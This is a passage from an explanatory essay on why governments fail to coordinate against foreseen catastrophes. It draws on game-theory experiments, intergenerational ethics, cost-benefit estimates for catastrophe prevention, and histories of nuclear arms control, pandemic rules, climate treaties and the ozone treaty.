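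Half the groups failed, even though success would have left each player with €20 instead of an expected €4. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, blames the rules, which did not allow the players to talk. He calculates what would happen if they could sign a treaty under which each pays €20. If one player refuses, the other five can commit to paying €84 in total, or €16.80 each, which leaves a gap of €36. The sixth player can then pay €36 and keep €4 for certain, or pay nothing and have a 10 per cent chance of keeping €40, which is also worth €4. So the player may as well fill the gap, and ends up with €4 instead of the treaty's €20. Nobody gains by refusing, so the treaty is self-enforcing without sanctions. This works only if the members commit first and everyone knows the exact target.

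In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players can communicate but may not know the threshold for avoiding a loss. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, each student lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. In other versions, a spinning wheel decided the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both, after the students had contributed. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

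| What the students did not know | Average group contribution (chips) | Groups that avoided the disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 |

In both groups that failed with a known threshold, a single student gave far less than promised. With an unknown threshold, 16 of the 20 groups contributed so little that disaster was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it. The students who didn't know the threshold talked more ambitiously than those who did. On average, they proposed about 167 chips per group and pledged about 157, but gave fewer than 80.

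The payoffs explain most of the difference. When everyone knows that 150 chips are necessary and each student gives 15, a student who holds back five expensive chips saves €5 but causes a €15 loss. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The chip costs the student €1 and is worth €0.20 to them (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05), but it is worth €2 to the group of ten. The uncertain threshold therefore brings back the prisoner's dilemma, even though the possible loss is the same.

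A little uncertainty about the threshold for disaster need not prevent cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, explain that, in theory, groups should succeed when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and fail when it is wide. With the payoffs of the 2012 experiment, the dividing line is a range of about 16 chips, because at that range a chip lowers the chance of disaster by enough to repay the person who buys it.

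These students accepted the same odds and the same losses, so their problem was coordination rather than a refusal to take the danger seriously. If governments behave similarly, convincing them that a disaster would be worse than they thought may change little, while better knowledge of what triggers it could change a lot. For many long-run risks, nobody has that knowledge. Barrett and Dannenberg think this is why countries agreed on a limit for global warming and then pledged too little to meet it. Unlike the students, though, a government that knows it may be wrong about the threshold can renegotiate in later years. The students also gave more than pure self-interest would predict. Many gave all ten of their cheap chips, although each cost them €0.10 and returned only €0.05.

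### Generations that cannot repay or punish

Every arrangement so far has relied on some countries being able to respond to what others do. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner points out that later generations cannot respond to earlier ones. In his "pure intergenerational problem", generations do not overlap, and each can enjoy goods that benefit it but leave the costs to its successors. He developed the argument in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, mainly with climate change in mind.

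Suppose each generation can give up 2 units to spare the next one a loss of 5. If they all do, every generation after the first is 3 units better off than if none do. But no generation can change what earlier ones did, so each is 2 units better off if it gives up nothing.

This looks like the prisoner's dilemma, but it is harder to solve. Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma would both sign a binding agreement if they could, since both would gain. The first generation would refuse to sign one with later generations, even if those generations could negotiate, because it would give up 2 units and receive no protection from anyone. Any generation whose predecessors did not contribute is in the same position. Repeated dealings do not help either. Barrett's four countries stay in their treaty because the others would stop cooperating if one left, but people in 2150 do nothing for people today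 that they could withhold.

Gardiner also warns of "moral corruption", his term for how easily people accept weak arguments for delay when they gain from it and those who would object most strongly have not been born.

Real generations overlap, which gives the young some power. The old depend on them for pensions and care, so the young could in principle support the old only if they had maintained the flood defences. If each generation made a similar bargain with the next, this could protect people far into the future. It works less well for harms that skip several generations, because those who caused the harm are dead before anyone has a reason to complain. Because generations overlap, people also have children and grandchildren to care about. Gardiner's generations are purely selfish, but experiments can partly test whether real people are.

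### Voting for people who come later

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues designed a game in which each group decides what to leave for the next. Groups of five online players divided 100 units, with each player allowed to take up to 20, as the Harvard Gazette (2014) reports. If a group took half or less, the next group started with a full pool, but if it took more, later groups got nothing. Later players could not reward or punish earlier ones.

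When each player decided alone, the groups almost always destroyed the resource, mostly because a minority took far more than their share. Even one such player can be enough. If four players take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the next group gets nothing.

When the players voted on how much everyone could take, they consistently preserved the resource. Each player received the median of the votes, so if three voted for 10 and two voted for 20, everyone got 10. Hauser and colleagues say voting worked because a majority could restrain the greedy players, and because people who would hold back only if others did could be sure their restraint would not be wasted. In later work with the same kind of game, Hauser found that voting did more than change what players believed about each other.

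Most players gave up money for strangers who could never repay it, which is good evidence that people care at least somewhat about those who come after them. But the sums were small, and the players knew exactly how much they could safely take. Voters deciding about the year 2100 know much less and would have to give up more.

Voting also failed when it did not bind everyone. If three players obey a vote to take 10 each and the other two take 20 each, the total is 70. A country's taxes bind even the people who voted against them, but a government that dislikes a treaty can stay out of it. So democratic voting may help a country look after its own future citizens but do little to protect future generations worldwide.

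### What would one large country gain by acting alone?

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* challenges both explanations, free riding between countries and neglect between generations. In it, Shulman and Thornley calculate the benefits of preventing global catastrophes and argue that the United States should spend far more on prevention even if it counts only American lives. Standard cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for road safety and pollution, is enough to justify the spending.

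A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk over the next century at 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17 per cent for the century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

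Shulman and Thornley list measures that would reduce the danger, such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, AI safety research and arms control. They estimate the total cost at $319.6 billion over ten years and round it up to $400 billion to be safe. They assume the whole package would lower the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

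The rest is arithmetic:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so a reduction of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. The US Department of Transportation values a life at between about $7 million and $16.5 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. At the lowest figure, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
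4. If all the benefit comes after ten years and future money loses 7 per cent of its value each year, this falls to $646 billion.
5. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are alive today, which makes their share about $517 billion.

The package costs $400 billion, so it is worth buying even without counting the benefits to foreigners or future generations. With the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley think are more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and 3 per cent a year), the benefits are about $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost.

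The result depends on a reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points, which nobody can measure. The package would break even at about 0.06 points. That is only about 3 per cent of the risk if Ord's estimates are right, but a third of it if the true risk is a tenth as large, which is much harder to believe. The case for the pandemic measures is more secure because it does not need an estimate of something that has never happened. Pandemics about as bad as Covid-19 have occurred roughly once a century. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost.

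If the calculation is roughly right, free riding cannot explain why the United States has not funded this package. The calculation leaves out what other countries would gain, unlike Charles Jones's model, which treats society as a single decision-maker. In Barrett's terms, the cost to the country is below its own benefit, so it should act whatever the others do. The fact that future generations cannot vote does not explain much either, because four-fifths of the benefit goes to people alive now. The remaining explanations are domestic, such as leaders who will leave office before the benefit arrives, or officials who do not believe the estimates.

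Free riding becomes a bigger part of the explanation once the cheapest measures are in place. Shulman and Thornley consider another measure that also lowers the risk by 0.1 points but costs $1 trillion. The United States would not fund it alone, because it is worth only $646 billion to Americans, but a group of countries could split the cost so that each gained more than it paid. Smaller countries face this problem at much lower costs. A country with a tenth of the American population and the same value per life would gain about $65 billion from the original $400 billion package, so it would not fund the package alone and would have good reason to wait for the United States to do so.

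The calculation also fits some kinds of prevention better than others. Measures against pandemics make up about $299 billion of the $319.6 billion, and a country can buy most of them on its own. The list also includes restoring an arms treaty with Russia and bringing a global ban on nuclear tests into force, which no country can do alone. Where safety depends on rivals holding back, as with nuclear arsenals or a race to build advanced AI, the benefit of one country's restraint depends on how the others respond, and a country cannot predict that response by adding up the lives saved at home. Free riding and mistrust therefore explain the lack of arms control better than they explain the lack of vaccines.

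Gardiner's problem remains for protection that does little for anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and help civilization recover. It would save few of the people who paid for it. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend as much on refuges as present citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future, and that people who care about later generations should try to persuade others to pay more.

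## What happened when dangers were foreseen but not controlled?

Scientists and officials gave early and fairly accurate warnings about nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, yet governments controlled none of them in time. Sometimes this was a failure of knowledge, because the people in charge did not know about the danger or did not believe in it. Sometimes it was a failure of incentive, as in the prisoner's dilemma, because a government stood to gain by not cooperating whatever the others did. And sometimes it was a failure of trust, as in the stag hunt, because governments would have done their part if they could have relied on the others to do theirs.

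### Szilard's warnings

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. He had read about atomic bombs in H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, and he feared that someone would build a real one. He gave his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists split uranium at the end of 1938, he asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing results that might help Germany. This could work only if every laboratory took part, and it failed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris published in the spring of 1939 and others then did the same.

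That summer Szilard drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb and asking for faster American research. Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939. Roosevelt set up a small committee on uranium, and by the end of 1941 he had approved the much larger effort that became the Manhattan Project. The German programme did not get far, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of early attempts to govern nuclear weapons. Szilard could not have known that, and his fear was reasonable. But he had warned one side in a possible race, and that side responded by trying to build a bomb first.

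The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on international control before an arms race started. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but the meeting mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. In September two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could provoke an arms race. They suggested sharing scientific information and allowing international inspections.

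In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, gave the same warning more bluntly. Szilard was a member, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes. The Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report, said that the bomb could not remain an American secret "for more than a few years" and that a nuclear arms race was certain without effective international control. The committee advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, which they thought would make a later agreement easier. They also pointed out that the United States would be especially exposed in an arms race because its people and industry were concentrated in a few cities.

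According to the Nuclear Museum, Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June 1945, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. Two months later the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

### The plan for international control

After Hiroshima, international control quickly became official policy. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and in January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out what to propose. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led its expert consultants, who finished their plan in March.

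The experts thought inspections alone would not be enough, because a country could build much of what it needed for a bomb while claiming to want only electricity. The plan therefore called for a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own every uranium mine and refinery in the world and run every activity with a military use. Countries could still have their own power stations, using fuel from the Authority that the experts wrongly believed could be made useless for weapons.

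The Authority's plants would be spread among several countries in a "strategic balance". If the arrangement broke down and each government seized the plants on its own soil, no country would have a great head start. This was meant to make the agreement self-enforcing, since a country that seized plants would expect the others to do the same. The agreement still depended on American and Soviet cooperation, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes, and its main safeguard was openness rather than immediate punishment.

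President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan at the UN, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch brought in friends who knew little about atomic matters and changed the plan. His version returned most mining and refining to private companies. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. On 14 June 1946, he told the commission's members they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005).

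Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan with the steps in the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so it would have given up its advantage before it knew whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as a veto.

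### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The two governments disagreed publicly about the veto, but Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered. They reasoned that if a country broke the treaty, the real sanction would be the threat of war, and a veto could not stop other countries from going to war.

The order of the steps mattered much more. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and laboratories at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs until near the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned what it wanted and then walked away. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards in the negotiation, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to show both at once.

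People who distrust each other can often make an exchange in small steps, so that neither gains much by quitting early. Two sides could destroy their bombs this way, a few at a time. But a side that reveals the location of a secret factory cannot make it secret again.

Inspections raised the same problem, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to strike. Soviet leaders had some reason to worry about this, since several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. So even two governments that wanted control would have struggled to agree on how to verify it.

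It is doubtful that both countries did want it. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and that historians think he was unlikely to accept any form of control. Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb, because they thought they needed it to defend Europe against the larger Soviet army. They would have had this reason even if the Soviet Union had never tried to build one. In terms of the earlier games, each country may have preferred to race even if the other held back. That would be a failure of incentive, which better inspections alone could not have solved.

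American leaders also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up quickly. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Most officials looked no more than a decade ahead and thought they could stay in front. Yet the War Department had had a better forecast since 1944, when it received Bush and Conant's four-year estimate.

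A more accurate forecast might not have led to cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe think that more alarming and detailed intelligence about the Soviet programme could have made a preventive attack a realistic option. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had often sided with pacifists, expected the United States and the Soviet Union to go to war, and he called on the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for peace. A member of one audience remembered him arguing for a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Such an attack would have killed a great many people to prevent a war that never came. Russell was looking far ahead, but his proposal was one of the bad imitations of foresight that Bostrom warned about.

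Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for several separate reasons, and that clearer policymaking would probably not have saved it. They list a few very different circumstances that might have, including Stalin's death in 1945, equal military power on both sides, less conflict over Europe and Asia, and policymakers who were "radically more long-termist". This gives some support to the idea that foresight was what was missing, but only as one remote possibility among several. They also have much better evidence about Washington than about Moscow.

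### Treaties after the arms race began

The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the Authority Oppenheimer had wanted, as *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts.

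The first major arms control treaty between the superpowers followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and the two countries came close to nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain. Talks on a complete ban had stalled over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow each year, so the treaty banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and underground tests continued.

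The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament, while the other members gave up the right to build them and accepted inspections. About 190 countries eventually joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did. In 1972 the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) capped some American and Soviet missiles. As the next round of talks approached, Congress was still looking for lessons in the failure of 1946, according to the foreword of the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*.

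The SALT agreements slowed some kinds of growth in nuclear arsenals but did not reverse it. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concedes that the agreements did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals, but credits them with preparing the way for later treaties that did. The world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s before it began to shrink. Bohr had hoped to prevent an arms race, and had made his case to Roosevelt 19 years before the test ban and 28 years before the first limits on missiles.

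### Pandemics before Covid-19

For pandemics, the ordinary process in which harm prompts reform worked quickly at least once. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. About 8,000 people in more than two dozen countries fell ill, and almost 800 died. At the time, international rules required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In May 2005 the WHO's members adopted new International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007 and now bind 196 countries. The regulations require a country to tell the WHO about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. They also required each country to build basic systems for detecting and responding to outbreaks by 2012.

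Most countries missed that deadline. The WHO could not punish them, and the regulations came with no large fund to help poor countries pay. Countries also still had a financial reason not to report outbreaks. Suppose that a prompt report costs a country $2 billion in lost trade and tourism but saves the world $50 billion, including $1 billion for the country itself. The country loses a net $1 billion by reporting, so a government that considers only its own citizens has reason not to report. The rest of the world could easily compensate the country, but the regulations did not provide for that.

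In September 2019 a board convened by the WHO and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. In October the Global Health Security Index scored every country's readiness, and the average was about 40 out of 100. The first known cases of Covid-19 appeared within about two months.

The experts foresaw the general danger but were worse at judging which countries were ready for it. The United States ranked first in the index, and later reported more deaths from Covid-19 than any other country. Its laboratories and hospitals had scored well, but the index could not predict how its leaders would act. A pandemic is therefore easier to foresee than the political response to it.

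### What went wrong in 2020

Governments at first lacked information because local officials in Wuhan suppressed it, but this explains only the first few weeks of delay. The WHO declared an international emergency, its highest level of alarm at the time, on 30 January 2020. Many governments did little until hospitals began to fill in March. An independent panel later called February a lost month. By then governments knew enough to order tests and protective equipment. As with the missing stockpiles, the delay probably had mostly domestic causes, including a reluctance to act on a threat that most people had not yet seen.

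Once governments did act, they stopped trusting each other for supplies. In early March, Germany and France restricted exports of masks while Italy was asking its neighbours for help. The World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports of medical goods by late April. This was partly a stag hunt. Each country would have been safer if all had kept trading, since few made everything they needed. But a country that kept exporting while others hoarded could have run out, so a government that expected others to hoard had good reason to hoard first. Recchia and Belfield point out that just-in-time delivery and global supply chains had made countries more vulnerable to this kind of disruption.

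Vaccines brought a clearer conflict of interests. COVAX, an international programme, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth dose only in January 2022, because rich countries had bought much of the early supply for themselves. Their governments understood the problem, but their voters wanted to be vaccinated first.

Governments also punished honest reporting. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported a new variant, later named Omicron, and within days many countries banned travellers from southern Africa. Any government that watched this learned that warning others early can lead to travel bans.

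The WHO estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million more deaths than usual in 2020 and 2021. The International Monetary Fund estimated that the lost output through 2024 would exceed $12 trillion.

### The Pandemic Agreement

In December 2021, while the pandemic was still under way, the WHO's members decided to negotiate a new agreement. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024. A year later, 124 countries voted for the text in committee, 11 abstained and none voted against, and the World Health Assembly adopted it the next day, on 20 May 2025. The United States took no part because President Trump had ordered its withdrawal from the WHO that January.

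Under the agreement's central bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produce during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. The negotiators could not agree on how this exchange would work, so they left the details to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains that no country can sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready.

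In May 2026 the annex was unfinished, and the negotiators asked for up to another year. After two more weeks of talks in July, they still disagreed about contracts, laboratory networks and what should count as a benefit. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that the central dispute is over whether companies should be able to use genetic sequences anonymously. Richer countries want to allow this, but poorer countries object that nobody could then tell which company owed them vaccines, so they would hand over their data with no guarantee of anything in return.

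This resembles the quarrel over stages in 1946. A country cannot take back a genetic sequence once laboratories everywhere have it, while the vaccines come months later from companies that may have promised them to someone else. Indonesia made a similar complaint in 2007, when it stopped sharing bird flu samples because it could not afford the vaccines made from them. Four years later, the WHO's members solved this problem for influenza with a separate system that includes contracts with manufacturers.

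Talks continued in September and November 2026. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, writes that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. His publisher, the Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries, which may not want to trade their main source of leverage for weak promises. The WHO's director-general has urged countries to hurry because another pandemic is a matter of "when, not if". Both positions are reasonable, but together they delay the agreement. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, the target is now May 2027, more than seven years after the emergency began. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

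### Climate change and the weight of costs

Governments had more warning about climate change than about either of the other dangers. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet. In 1965 scientific advisers told President Johnson that fossil fuels might noticeably change the climate by the end of the century. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. The central estimate is still about 3°C. The panel's report also warned that waiting to see might mean waiting until it was too late.

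By 1990 the UN's scientific panel on climate change had published its first assessment, and uncertainty about the details no longer justified doing nothing. Companies that sold fossil fuels nevertheless paid for campaigns to make the science look more doubtful than it was. Conflicting incentives therefore also left people misinformed about the risk.

Governments have tried several kinds of agreement since then.

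| Agreement | What countries undertook | Who took part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework Convention, 1992 | Rich countries would aim to bring emissions back to 1990 levels | 198 parties |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Industrial countries would cut emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels on average in 2008–2012 | 192 parties, but the United States never ratified it and Canada left |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Countries would make voluntary pledges, and rich ones would raise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020 | The conference only took note of it |
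| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Each country would set its own target and update it every five years | Nearly every country, though the United States has left twice |

The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets but exempted developing countries, on the grounds that rich countries had caused most of the problem and could better afford to act. In July 1997, before negotiations had finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate. China, which had no target, became the largest emitter about a decade later. The countries that remained bound by targets met them overall, partly because Soviet-era industry had collapsed, but global emissions kept rising.

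At Copenhagen, governments failed to agree on a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Rich countries met their goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance for poorer countries two years late, by the usual official count, which gave those countries another reason to distrust their promises. In Paris, negotiators let each country choose its own target, with no penalty for missing it, and nearly every country joined. This is close to what Barrett's model of treaties predicts, since Kyoto demanded more and lost important members, while Paris let each country set itself a weak target.

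Inger Andersen, head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), said in Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) that countries had had three attempts to deliver on the Paris Agreement and had fallen short each time. By September 2025, only 60 countries, which produce 63 per cent of global emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035.

### Emissions and projected warming

Countries agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but UNEP now says they can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). By UNEP's figures, they would need to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 to limit the excess as far as possible, but their pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent even if all were kept. Annual greenhouse gas emissions in 2035 would then be 18 to 20 billion tonnes above the necessary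 level, measured by their warming effect. That is about a third of the 2025 total, which was about 58.4 billion tonnes.

| What governments do | Projected warming by 2100 |
| --- | --- |
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C |
| Carry out their pledges and continue similar efforts | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

The planet has already warmed by about 1.4°C. UNEP's outlook is worse than it was a year earlier, when it projected 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept their pledges. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), a co-author of the new report attributes the change to the United States formally leaving the Paris Agreement and to scientists revising past emissions upwards. The US State Department had rejected the previous year's report with an objection that did not depend on how fast the planet was warming: environmental agreements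 "must not place undue burdens on the US", as Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) reports.

There has been some progress on climate change. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP projected warming of 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Projections have since fallen, helped by better policies and cheap solar and wind power, but nobody can say exactly how much of the drop the agreement itself caused. Some of the change in recent projections also came from new calculation methods.

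Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels may fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. But researchers quoted in Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) attribute the drop partly to the Iran war, which raised oil prices, and expect emissions to rebound when the shock ends. The total would still be more than double the 1983 figure, judging by a comparison in The Independent's *Relentless rise in carbon pollution from fossil fuels slightly dampens climate-fighting hopes* (2025).

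In November 2026, the annual climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, without an overall agreement. The final draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026). The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the draft. Poorer countries were also unhappy. At the previous conference, countries had promised to triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035, but in Antalya they could not agree on the starting figure, so nobody can properly track the promise.

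Observers disagree about who was to blame for the collapse of the "Antalya pact" at COP31. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) reports that a small group of countries blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and a majority then refused a text without one. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which they say threatened to walk out although many developing countries would have accepted the draft. On either account, the consensus requirement let a minority stop everyone else. Countries still agreed on 36 narrower items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

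Incentives explain more of the failure to control climate change than lack of knowledge or trust does. Most countries can gain by leaving emissions cuts to others, and an oil exporter may lose from an agreement even if every other country keeps to it. Distrust makes this worse, particularly over money. But verification has never been the main obstacle. The United States, for example, could have found out whether China was burning coal without sending inspectors.

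### What three failures can and cannot prove

These three cases were chosen because control failed or came late, so they can show something about how foresight fails, but not how often. They leave out successes. For example, governments restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer before most of the expected harm occurred.

The cases are also not fully independent. The United States was central to each, and all three negotiations took place in UN bodies where a few countries could block or weaken an agreement. Some of the similarities may come from these shared features rather than from the nature of long-run risks. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the nuclear episode is only one observation, because a single large shock might have changed how it ended. They recommend learning more from how people reasoned and bargained than from the final result.

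The result is hard to judge. Bohr and Franck were right to expect an arms race, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the catastrophe they feared most has not happened. Deterrence may have made war less likely than they thought, or the world may have been lucky, and we cannot tell which from a single history.

The three cases show that a good warning is not enough for coordination. Bush and Conant's estimate, the pandemic warnings of 2019 and the climate science of 1979 all reached governments in time to be useful. But these failures are only a weak test of the separate claim that coordination *requires* foresight.

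The mechanisms that governments did build mostly followed a crisis. The test ban came after the Cuban crisis, the health regulations after SARS and the Pandemic Agreement after Covid-19. The climate convention is the exception. Governments agreed to it in 1992 mainly because of forecasts, long before most voters had noticed any harm, but it set no binding limits on emissions. This pattern fits the moderate version of the claim, that without foresight the mechanisms usually come too late. The convention also shows that acting early can produce a treaty that is too weak.

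Someone could reply that truly wise leaders would have secured a strong treaty in 1992, or accepted international control of the bomb in 1946. We have to judge failures, like successes, by what people knew before the outcome. Stimson had the four-year estimate in writing in 1944, and many of the officials who later counted on a long American monopoly could have asked why Bush and Conant disagreed.

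## When has coordination come before the harm?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is probably the best evidence that people can coordinate ahead of a global danger. But some of the countries and companies involved would have gained from it anyway, so foresight may not be the reason it worked.

### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, had passed the usual industrial safety tests. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that nobody had considered what CFCs might do thirty miles up. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Because it is a catalyst,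 one chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

The link between CFCs and ozone loss was only a hypothesis, but American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans, as EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) records. The sacrifice was small, because few people depend on spray cans. European governments refused to do the same. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports and listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers.

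The scientific case then got weaker for a while. In 1982 and 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from well over 10 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. American negotiators said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known this earlier. In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to ban them too, which would have cost Americans almost nothing.

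*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* gives 22 March 1985 as the date countries adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments had therefore signed the first ozone treaty based on a theory. But the convention set no limits on CFCs, much as the climate convention of 1992 set no binding limits on greenhouse gases.

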